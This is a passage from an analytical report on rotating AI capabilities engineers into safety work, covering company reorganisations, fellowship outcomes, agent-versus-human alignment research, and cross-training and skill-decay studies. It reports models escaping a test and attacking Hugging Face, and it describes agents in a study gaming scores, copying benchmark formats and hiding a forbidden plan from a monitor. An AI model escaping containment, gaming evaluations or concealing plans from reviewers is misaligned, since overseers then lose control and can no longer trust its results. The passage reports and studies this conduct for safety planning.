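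The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether these people still make up a team. This matters for rotation because a visitor needs someone to assign and check her work, and she needs to see how the separate tests add up to a judgement about a model. Specialists in different places could teach her the first test well enough, but without a working central team, it is less clear who would teach her the rest.

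Some of the people who might have supervised visitors have also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the company's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". These four were leaders who probably did little day-to-day supervision, so we can't tell from the list how many mentors the company lost. But the departures and reorganization would make it hard to plan a rotation, since an engineer given a pause role on the Preparedness team in June would have had to check in August whether the team still existed.

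In October, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, whom it accused of a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers said the firings would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns. If they are right, the firings would have the same effect on staff who rotate through safety teams. An engineer on a three-month posting still depends on her home team for her next promotion, and may be even less willing than a permanent member of the safety team to report that a colleague's model looks dangerous.

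### Is a merger an alternative to rotation?

The stated purpose of the July merger sounds similar to that of rotation. Chen reported that OpenAI's chief research officer said it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

Merging safety and development teams can give safety staff more influence over model development than a rotation can. An engineer who visits the evaluations team learns how it works, but the team has no more power after she leaves. After a merger, a safety researcher whose manager also runs model development may hear about a training run while there is still time to change it.

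But merging research and safety teams doesn't by itself train staff in both kinds of work. An RL engineer can report to the vice president of research and safety for years without ever running an evaluation. Whether she learns safety work depends on whether the merged teams share projects, which Anthropic's RL and alignment training teams seem to do without a merger. A merger also gives the executive in charge the conflict of interest described earlier.

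A merger also takes engineers off their work for very little time, while a rotation takes them off it for months. This makes a merger more attractive to a company in a hurry, but a weaker sign of commitment. A merger may even make it harder for the company to host visitors if it scatters specialists among model-building teams, where each has fewer colleagues in the same field and less time to teach.

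A merger and a rotation are better seen as complements. A company could check whether its merger had made a rotation unnecessary by counting the capabilities engineers who can run a standard evaluation alone, before the merger and a year after it, but no company has published such a count.

### What OpenAI's staff did during its training pauses

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer,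 and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates its restart to 28 August.

The company used the time to isolate its training systems, extend its monitoring, and strengthen its alignment training and the standards models had to meet. This took "substantial engineering work", and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to frontier research. It doesn't say who did the engineering. Researchers whose runs had stopped may well have done much of it, because they knew the workloads that had to be moved. That would be an informal redeployment within their own teams, similar to what environment owners did at Anthropic in April.

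According to the headline summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026), OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. Some of those resources were certainly computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it, and it moved safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments before other workloads, but neither fact implies that any staff changed jobs.

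Few capabilities staff probably needed to move to safety teams during OpenAI's pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, along with other research and work on customer products. A partial pause like this leaves most staff busy, and those it affects have repairs to make before they can restart. The proposals in the previous section are instead for a company that stops all capabilities work and has hundreds of people with nothing to do.

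In the earlier example, even an engineer who had already done a posting needed three weeks of onboarding, which is longer than a two-week pause. Pauses this short suit only visitors who can start almost at once, perhaps because they helped the same team a few months earlier. Rotation is more relevant to a pause of several months, which neither company has yet made across its capabilities work.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, evaluation and other tool-using work with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended pause would better test whether capabilities staff can move to safety work, but there is no public account yet of what they did during this one.

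Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and he wanted more of the extra time used to build preventative controls. A staffing plan would help with both. If engineers know beforehand which controls they would work on, they spend less of a short pause getting organised.

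### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less information is public about the other large developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft have reorganised teams that work on responsible AI, a broad field that includes problems such as bias and privacy and only partly overlaps with the safety work discussed here.

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be closer to where its models are built. OpenAI gave nearly the same reason for its merger two years later. The Information reported that Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that develops generative AI products. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members of an ethics team after a reorganisation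 moved most of the team to other parts of the company.

All of these were reorganisations, and none gave a capabilities engineer time in a safety team. They may have spread knowledge of safety among model builders, if the people who moved kept doing the same work and their new colleagues paid attention. No comparable reorganisation at xAI is publicly known, and none of the four companies appears to have announced a rotation or a course in safety methods for its capabilities researchers.

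### What may have gone unreported

A programme could exist even though nobody has found one. Companies rarely publish details of their internal training or the terms on which managers lend each other staff. Their safety frameworks mostly set out which model capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards should follow, so a company could run a rotation for years without having an obvious place to mention it.

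Anthropic's redeployment shows that even a large staff move can go undisclosed for months. It involved at least 150 people and stopped most new product development, but the company did not describe it publicly until almost five months after it began. Outsiders would be far less likely to notice a rotation that sent ten engineers a year to an evaluations team, and less likely still to notice ordinary permanent transfers. Such transfers are probably common, since MATS Research heard that developers fill safety implementation jobs from among their own engineers.

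A company with a large programme would, however, have good reasons to publicise it. Recruiters could offer it to engineers who want variety, and executives could cite it when critics accuse the company of neglecting safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of their safety improvements in August 2026, and neither mentioned a rotation programme, so it is unlikely that either runs a large, established one. Small or informal arrangements are still quite possible at both. The lack of reports is weak evidence about the other four companies.

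The table gives the known events. None of them is a rotation.

| Company | Event | Type | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Product engineers move to security, reliability and privacy, from April 2026 | Redeployment | About 150 | Anthropic; Nolan |
| Anthropic | Pretraining and RL researchers move to safeguards and security, 2026 | Redeployment or secondment | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
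| Anthropic | Owners of RL environments test and repair them, April 2026 | No change of team | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness joins a healthcare team | Transfer out of safety work | 1 | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| OpenAI | Mission Alignment team broken up, February 2026 | Reorganisation with permanent transfers | 7 | Platformer |
| OpenAI | Safety teams placed under a head of research and safety, July 2026 | Reorganisation | Not disclosed | Stan |
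| OpenAI | Preparedness work divided by subject, July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding the team | Reorganisation | Not disclosed | Constantin |
| OpenAI | Partial training pause, summer 2026 | No staff moves disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Google | Responsible-AI teams move to Google DeepMind, April 2024 | Reorganisation | Not disclosed | Pichai's announcement |
| Meta | Responsible AI team split up, November 2023 | Reorganisation | Not disclosed | The Information |
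| Microsoft | Ethics team reduced, then closed, by March 2023 | Reorganisation, then layoffs | Not given here | Schiffer and Newton |
| xAI | No event publicly known | – | – | – |

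## How long engineers take to become useful in safety research

No frontier AI developer has published how long its capabilities staff take to become useful in safety work. The best evidence comes from hiring managers, courses and fellowships that prepare people for AI safety careers, and a few people who changed fields. It suggests that a capabilities engineer could help with safety implementation or routine evaluations within weeks, but would need many months, possibly more than a year, before leading research without guidance. Experiments with AI agents complicate this estimate, because agents do best at the same well-defined tasks that newcomers learn fastest.

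### What hiring managers report

The 23 interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 come closest to a survey of the people who would supervise new staff. John Teichman conducted them all and wrote up his overall impressions. He spoke mostly to team leads, founders and hiring managers at organisations that MATS Research picked from its own knowledge of the field. MATS Research runs a fellowship for junior researchers, so it has some interest in concluding that employers need better-prepared ones.

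Because supervisors are scarce, these organisations have little time to train people. They look for candidates who can contribute right away, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. An engineer on rotation has an advantage because her host team can ask her manager what she is good at, but once she arrives, she needs time from the same few supervisors.

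Some larger organisations, by contrast, clearly had room for more people but couldn't get approval for more positions. If a frontier developer's safety teams have this problem, rotation would suit them well, because a visitor would presumably still count towards her home team's headcount.

Interviewees also said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. This is a bad sign for twelve-week postings, because onboarding ends only when someone can work without close supervision. Either few people become independent in three months, or mentors can't tell who has. Either way, a company would be wrong to assume that everyone who completes a posting is ready to do research. Some organisations wanted four-week trials instead, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates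 but produce less research. A company could similarly use short visits to find engineers with a talent for research, and reserve long postings for them.

These problems mainly concern the research track. An engineer on the implementation track might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, people can't study this work outside a frontier developer, and it takes senior engineering skills that usually come from years in industry. Many capabilities engineers already have those skills and face similar trade-offs whenever they change how a model is trained. The RL engineer would have to learn what the team counts as harmful and how it measures harm. That might take a few weeks, though the interviewees gave no figure.

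Research differs in that it requires deciding which experiments to run. Suppose a model stops deceiving users in tests after a change to its training. A researcher has to work out whether the model has become more honest or has learned to recognise tests, and which experiment would tell the two apart. The RL engineer could probably run that experiment on her first day, but learning to choose it would be much harder.

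### What a five-week course can teach

ARENA, a London course in technical skills for AI safety, gives the most detailed figures on learning times. Its eighth cohort met in May and June 2026 and spent a week each on neural network basics, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. In the evaluations week, participants practised threat modelling, built tests for models and agents, and learned to use Inspect, a testing library from the UK AI Security Institute.

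ARENA surveyed its 26 graduates before and after the course. On a ten-point scale, their average confidence with evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3, and their confidence in designing them rose from 5.0 to 8.1. These are self-ratings, and ARENA reports no test of whether the graduates could run an evaluation alone.

The participants also estimated how long it would have taken them to learn each topic on their own. The last column of this table is a judgement about the engineer from the code RL team.

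| Topic (one week in class) | Estimated time to learn alone | New to the RL engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.6 weeks | No |
| Interpretability | 2.4 weeks | Mostly |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 weeks | No |
| Evaluations | 1.3 weeks | Mostly |

She already knows more than half of the course. Learning the rest would take her about 3.7 weeks alone or two weeks in class, so teaching it to her in advance would save at most that much time in an emergency. If she were only joining an evaluations team, it would save little more than a week.

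Those estimates are guesses, but they have been fairly stable. The latest ARENA cohort put the total at 9.6 weeks, and an earlier cohort that took a four-week version of the course put it at 9.3. The estimates may be too high for an experienced engineer, because only four of the 26 participants had worked as professional software engineers for over a year. But some participants got through only about half of the interpretability material. Some also wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, which suggests that a week is enough to learn the tools but not enough to learn how to judge an evaluation's quality.

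One participant thought the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than the time it saved. Employees may need the same structure. An engineer whose manager suggests reading about evaluations when she has time will probably never do it, whereas a posting or a scheduled course sets aside time for it. But the company would have to keep its course up to date, since ARENA finds that methods in this field can become obsolete within months.

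### What fellows produce in a few months

Fellowships give an idea of what newcomers can do once they start research. MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. According to MATS, its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and gave each fellow a dedicated research manager, while its first autumn programme, which began in late September, lasts 10 weeks. The Anthropic Fellows Program originally lasted six months and now lasts four. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, and applicants need no PhD or previous machine learning experience.

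More than 500 researchers have taken part in MATS, and MATS says they have co-authored over 200 papers. More than 200 people have been Anthropic fellows since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. For earlier cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% had produced papers. The newer figure may be lower because some fellows haven't finished, or because some papers haven't been published. The fellows' published work includes Petri, a model-testing tool that Anthropic's alignment team has since updated. So people new to the field can, within months, help build a tool that a safety team uses.

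However, a paper written with a mentor doesn't show that its author could have managed without one. Four months is therefore more like the minimum time to become capable of independent research than the average. The figure also comes from people who had far more supervision than a team could give several hundred colleagues at once.

The programmes' employment figures are even less useful for estimating onboarding time. MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, but many of them might have done so anyway. In its job advertisement *Impact Analyst*, MATS says it wants to measure its counterfactual effect, "not raw outcome counts". The distinction matters at ARENA, where six members of the latest cohort had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Only two people were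 in a hiring process because of the course.

People also move from safety research to capabilities work. A 2024 MATS survey found one former fellow on Anthropic's pretraining team and another working on both alignment and pretraining there. The Anthropic Fellows Program now has tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, as well as in safety and security. This is further evidence that the technical skills overlap, and it means the programme's future totals will be a weaker measure of safety work.

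### Why volunteers are an imperfect guide

ARENA admitted fewer than one in twenty of its 571 applicants. One of its two main criteria was how likely an applicant was to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. A rotation would take people who had already chosen general AI development.

This difference probably matters most for slow learning that depends on interest. Fellows give up several months because they want to do this work, and many will read about it in the evenings. If a company rotates everyone on a team, some will be impatient to go back, and their hosts will spend more time on them and get less from them. Voluntary postings would prepare only the people who were willing, and the company may need the others too in a large redeployment.

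Rotated staff have an advantage over Anthropic's fellows in engineering skill and knowledge of the company. Capabilities engineers can already navigate the company's codebase when they arrive, while the fellows never have to do so because they mostly use open models and public tools. MATS Research's interviewees considered this ability essential at frontier developers and said that candidates often lacked it.

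The fellowship programmes probably overstate how long a capabilities engineer would need to become useful in implementation or evaluations, because fellows spend much of their time learning things she already knows. They may well understate how long she would need to develop research judgement, because they select fellows for interest and talent, and even the best fellows work closely with a mentor.

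### Two people who changed fields

Alex Irpan worked on robotics at Google for eight years before he joined Google DeepMind's AI safety team in the summer of 2024. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) expected some of his experience to carry over, because he thought other kinds of AI would start to face the problems he knew from robots. His main interest had always been how agents learn to choose good actions, and his favourite method, reinforcement learning, had become important for language models. He had also followed AI safety for a while, but he thought it would take time to build up expertise again, and planned to choose projects that used his old skills while he caught up.

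He wrote this at the start, so it records what he expected rather than what happened. Some evidence of the outcome comes from an October 2025 paper with Irpan as first author, cited in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Irpan's paper describes training models to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains flattery or a jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's safety training. It appeared about fifteen months after he changed teams, but he may have been useful much sooner, since papers appear long after the work begins.

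Irpan is a favourable case because he had considered leaving robotics for three years, chose his new field himself and was already a senior researcher. His old team also lost one of its longest-serving members, and a company would repeat that loss each time it rotated one of its most experienced people. His plan for catching up would still work for a visitor with less experience. For example, an evaluations team could first ask the RL engineer to find ways of cheating on its coding tests, and leave threat modelling until later.

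Gretta Duleba, a software engineer by background, gives a less encouraging account. She began working full-time towards alignment research on 1 January 2026. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026), she wrote that she had spent far more of the year so far on study than on new ideas, because her deep technical background had several important gaps. She works with John Wentworth on natural abstractions, a theory about which concepts different minds will tend to share. This work is much further from ordinary engineering than anything an evaluations team does, so her experience is weak evidence of how long an engineer would need to become useful on such a team.

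Her account includes a rare figure for supervision time. A few hours of explanation from Wentworth gave her about a week of material to study. If other mentors manage the same, a visitor wouldn't need all-day supervision while studying. But once the visitor has results, somebody has to check them, and that may take longer than explaining a theory.

### AI agents against 28 researchers

In an August 2026 study carried out largely at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this research themselves. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known alignment failures in small models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

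Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. The rules barred them from using test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour. A method failed if it made the trained model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

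The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the study combined the scores with a geometric mean. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a large gain on one benchmark can't make up for no gain on the others.

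For comparison, 28 human researchers wrote 30 proposals on seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each proposal but couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed.

The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model use, while they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents would overtake the best human proposal for about $130 plus the cost of the GPUs, while a single human proposal could cost $1,200.

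The agents seem to outperform people most on deception, but their best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The first figure averages the best results from several runs, each with many attempts, and the second averages all the proposals from six people.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't iterate. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it was probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier developers might have more time, resources and incentive to find stronger ideas. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

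They also ran a fairer test of whether human direction helps. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human proposals and could improve or abandon it. In another 30, the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas altogether.

For this kind of problem, research taste seems to matter less than the number of ideas someone can test. Even people with years of experience couldn't reliably pick a winning method in advance. But an agent can make the same attempts for $4 an hour, so this doesn't help newcomers with strong engineering skills as much as it otherwise would.

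### Fewer people, or better judges?

The simplest prediction is that agents will reduce the number of extra people a company needs in an emergency, and the same study gives this some support at a realistic scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only ten failures.

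There may also be plenty of other work for people. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents could outperform human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. But they also reported having far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. A company with that backlog could give the well-defined problems to agents and still want every capable person it could find.

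Those people would have to decide what the agents should aim for, and the study shows how easily a poor choice can make a problem look mostly solved. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other, by the same measure.

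A high score didn't always identify the safest model either. On deception, the winning method did no better in a separate audit than one from the middle of the rankings. Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, an agent copied a benchmark's format or hid the nature of a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these became a reported method, but Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating so openly in their reasoning.

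AI did most of the checking in this study. Checking all 1,601 attempts by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take one person about 13 working weeks. But someone has to know when the AI reviewer is wrong. MATS Research's interviewees had already noticed a similar problem in programming, where senior engineers recognise and correct poorly designed code from an AI, while junior ones often accept it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste and the ability to direct AI systems.

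Safety researchers need judgement most where no good benchmark exists. An early version of the agents study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and refers only to "well-characterized" failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. Agents working on these tasks could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even without trying to deceive anyone. A company that had just moved hundreds of inexperienced people into safety work would have trouble noticing such an error.

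Agents therefore probably reduce the number of people a company needs but lengthen each person's onboarding, because the tasks that are quickest to learn are automated first. The RL engineer has a head start on some of the remaining tasks, since she already writes tests that models may exploit. An evaluations team could test how much this helps her by giving her records of old agent runs, some with hidden flaws such as the prompt-injection method that worked on only one benchmark, and asking which results she would trust. If permanent staff did the same exercise, the company could see how many weeks it took her to match them.

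## Experiments on cross-training and on how fast skills fade

Fellows and volunteers may do well in safety work for reasons that have little to do with their training. Experiments can separate the effect of training from those other reasons by assigning people to training at random. Psychologists have run several such experiments on cross-training, mostly with students in small simulated crews. Teams whose members learned one another's jobs generally worked together better, though other kinds of team training sometimes helped more. The experiments didn't test whether people could take over a teammate's job months later, which is closer to what a redeployment would require. Research on skill fade suggests that without practice people would lose much of what they had learned within a year.

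### Learning a teammate's job

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to four versions of a simulated flight task, with or without cross-training and with a heavy or light workload. The cross-trained teams had better teamwork, communication and performance. The researchers expected the benefit to depend on workload, but the results didn't support this. With an average of only 20 students per version, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

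The training was assigned at random, so able or keen students were as likely to receive it as not. A company that picks its best engineers for a rotation can't tell as easily whether the rotation caused their later success.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998), in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, followed this up with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Taking turns in each other's roles, which psychologists call positional rotation, worked well as a method of cross-training. But swapping roles within a team of three is a much smaller step than joining another team for three months.

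A company could also cross-train an engineer with less effort than a rotation takes, by telling her what the evaluations team does, letting her watch someone run an evaluation, or having her run one herself. Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002), in *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, compared these levels of exposure in two computer-simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training gave team members a more similar understanding of how they should work together (a "shared mental model"). Teams that shared more of this understanding performed better because they coordinated better.

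Sabella's dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, also describes 135 psychology undergraduates in 45 teams and compares telling people about a teammate's job with showing it to them. It probably reports the first of the two experiments, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

UC San Diego's annotated reading list *Cross training* summarises a study by Cooke and colleagues (2000) in which full cross-training improved people's knowledge of their teammates' roles, while teaching them only the concepts helped little. If the same is true at an AI developer, capabilities staff would learn much less from a lecture on evaluations than from running an evaluation.

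In all of these experiments, people learned a teammate's job to do their own job better alongside that teammate. The RL engineer could benefit in the same way without changing teams. After watching the evaluations team, she might realise that her new training environment closely resembles one of its tests, and warn the team that the model will have practised for it. But if she were redeployed, she would have to build and run the test herself, and good coordination is only weak evidence that she could.

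### Comparisons with other kinds of team training

*Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (Salas, Nichols and Driskell, 2007) is a meta-analysis of cross-training, coordination and adaptation training, and guided self-correction, in which a team learns to review its own performance. Overall, team training had a small-to-moderate effect on performance, and the most effective programmes seemed to include coordination and adaptation. Salas and colleagues concluded that the best training would teach teams to change how they coordinate and to manage with less communication.

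Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, made a more direct comparison using simulated drones. They assigned 26 teams to cross-training, standard training in procedures, or perturbation training, in which the experimenters disrupted a team's usual way of coordinating so that it had to find another. The teams flew nine missions, three of which tested how they handled something new. Perturbation-trained teams did best in two of these tests, and cross-trained teams in the third. Teams given standard training were the least adaptable.

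These results conflict less than they seem to. Volpe and colleagues compared cross-training with no cross-training, which is easier to beat than another good programme. Gorman and colleagues also tested teams on unfamiliar problems. Knowing a teammate's job helps a person predict what that teammate will do next, but the prediction is less useful once the normal routine breaks down. Teams that have practised under disruption have at least had to improvise before. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about which training is best, because it compares programmes from different studies, which may have used different tasks and participants.

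A sudden pause would put an AI developer in an unfamiliar situation, so it might be good to include a drill in a posting. For example, the evaluations team could run a test with visiting engineers while its usual software was unavailable. But the drill probably wouldn't help visitors who couldn't yet run the test under normal conditions.

Moving people between teams does not necessarily make the teams less adaptable. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) found that teams with mixed membership, which had no long history of working together, adapted better than established ones. The finding is mildly encouraging for redeployment, but it concerns coordination, not how long a newcomer takes to learn an unfamiliar job.

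### How much people forget

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. They measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary:

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

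If the average falls from 80 to 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is −1. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Twenty-five years later, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis using studies from the same period, but covered only procedural skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. The right-hand column gives Tatel's results for accuracy.

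| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Results combined | Movement skills, accuracy (Tatel) | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 | Included in next row | – |
| 1–7 days | −1.01 | 89 | −0.13 | 91 |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 | 13 | −0.75 | 9 |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 | 19 | −0.66 | 14 |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 | 33 | −0.71 | 67 |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 | 7 | −0.18 | 2 |
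| 181–365 days | −1.03 | 11 | −1.12 | 6 |
| Over 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | −2.51 | 7 |

Neither column shows a smooth decline. In the first, people seem to have forgotten more after a week than after two months, which forgetting alone can't explain. The rows come from different studies with different tasks, so the differences between them partly reflect what people had learned. Longer gaps still tend to go with larger losses, but the figures for gaps of more than three months come from very few studies.

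The abstract by Arthur and colleagues gives a *d* of −1.4 for gaps of more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap scores below about 92% of people who have just finished training. Arthur and colleagues also state that the average participant performed at less than 92% of the earlier level after a year without practice, which sounds like a loss of only 8% and appears to misread the statistic.

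*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's work, handles time better because it treats the gap as a continuous number of months instead of sorting studies into periods. It draws on 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for combined measures.

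Long gaps are still rare in this research. In the dissertation's main analysis, 44% of the gaps were shorter than a week, and only 14 of the 493 were longer than a year. But Tatel cites a result from medicine, where only 5% of students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

Forgotten skills are usually quicker to learn a second time. In early experiments that Tatel describes, psychologists taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for years and then started again. They had lost some of their ability, but they regained it faster than they had first learned it. For an AI developer, the speed of relearning matters more than the score on the first day back, because onboarding time includes relearning time.

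### Which skills fade fastest

Much safety work is mental and depends on accuracy, and both features are associated with faster forgetting. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, against 0.75 for physical ones. The loss was 1.00 when researchers measured accuracy and 0.32 when they measured speed. An engineer returning to evaluations might therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. She might also slow down to avoid mistakes, in which case a test of accuracy alone would understate her loss.

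Evidence is mixed on whether people forget fixed procedures more than open-ended tasks. Fixed procedures, such as pre-flight checks, have set steps and a clear end, unlike open-ended tasks such as problem solving. Arthur and colleagues found less forgetting for fixed procedures, contrary to their prediction, but this may be because most of the open-ended tasks were cognitive. Wang's 2010 dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more forgetting for fixed procedures in an analysis that also accounted for cognitive demands and time.

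For an evaluations team, the fixed procedures include starting a test with the right settings. Even if engineers forget these procedures quickly, a checklist can remind them, but it helps much less in deciding whether a model passed because it was safe or because it recognised the test.

How much people retain can also depend on whether conditions have changed since training. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when the later test used the same setting and procedure as the first, and 2.07 when something had changed, though the second figure comes from only four results. Refreshers should therefore use the host team's current tools, which may have changed since the posting.

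Practising beyond the first success also appears to help. Arthur and colleagues could barely test this because most of the studies they analysed didn't report it, but they cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit. An engineer who runs five evaluations during a posting will probably remember more than an engineer who leaves after the first successful one.

### How often to schedule refreshers

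The 2025 review gives a rough way to choose the interval between refreshers. Suppose people forget at a steady rate and lose half their gain from training after *h* months. After *t* months they have lost:

share of gain lost = *t* / 2*h*

A company willing to lose a share *f* of a gain, up to 100%, needs a refresher every 2*hf* months. For accuracy, *h* is 6.5 months, so keeping at least three-quarters of the gain requires a refresher every 2 × 6.5 × 0.25 months, or just over three months.

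| Months without practice | Accuracy gain lost | Combined gain lost | Speed gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| 6 | 46% | 27% | 23% |
| 12 | 92% | 55% | 46% |
| 21 | 100% | 95% | 81% |

The last row matches the earlier example of an engineer who spends three months with the evaluations team every second year. At this rate, she would lose her whole gain in accuracy 13 months after leaving the team and have none of it for the remaining eight months before her next posting. If she were redeployed at a random moment between postings, she would have 31% of the gain left on average.

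Her skills could fade faster or slower than the formula implies. The review covers skills that involve movement, and cognitive skills seem to fade faster. If people lose skills quickly at first and slowly later, as earlier reviews suggested, she would need her first refresher sooner but could then wait longer for the next. But she still uses part of what she learned whenever she writes a verifier. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which people with previous training retained more than beginners who had reached the same level.

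Some skills may not be worth refreshing. ARENA's participants thought they could have learned the material from its week on evaluations on their own in 1.3 weeks. A two-day refresher every three months would take eight working days a year, and would mainly save about a week of learning in an emergency that may never happen. It would take less time to let the engineer forget the tools and teach her again when necessary.

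Refreshers make more sense for judgement, which takes much longer to acquire. Every three months, the engineer could repeat the earlier exercise of judging old agent runs and compare her answers with the permanent staff's. The comparison is important because Tatel cites research in which simple refreshers often failed to restore soldiers' skills at tasks such as operating a tank's missile launcher.

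### What carries over to AI developers

The size of the improvement in teamwork is the result that transfers least well to AI companies. Most of the experiments used short sessions with students who had never worked together. The tasks had clear rules and a score, and learning a teammate's role in a simulator is far easier than entering a research field where people disagree about what to measure. In an older meta-analysis of team research, described in a National Academies book, 79% of the studies took place in laboratories and the average team had 3.2 members. The effects were strongest in highly rated laboratory studies and in smaller teams, so a large company should expect a smaller improvement.

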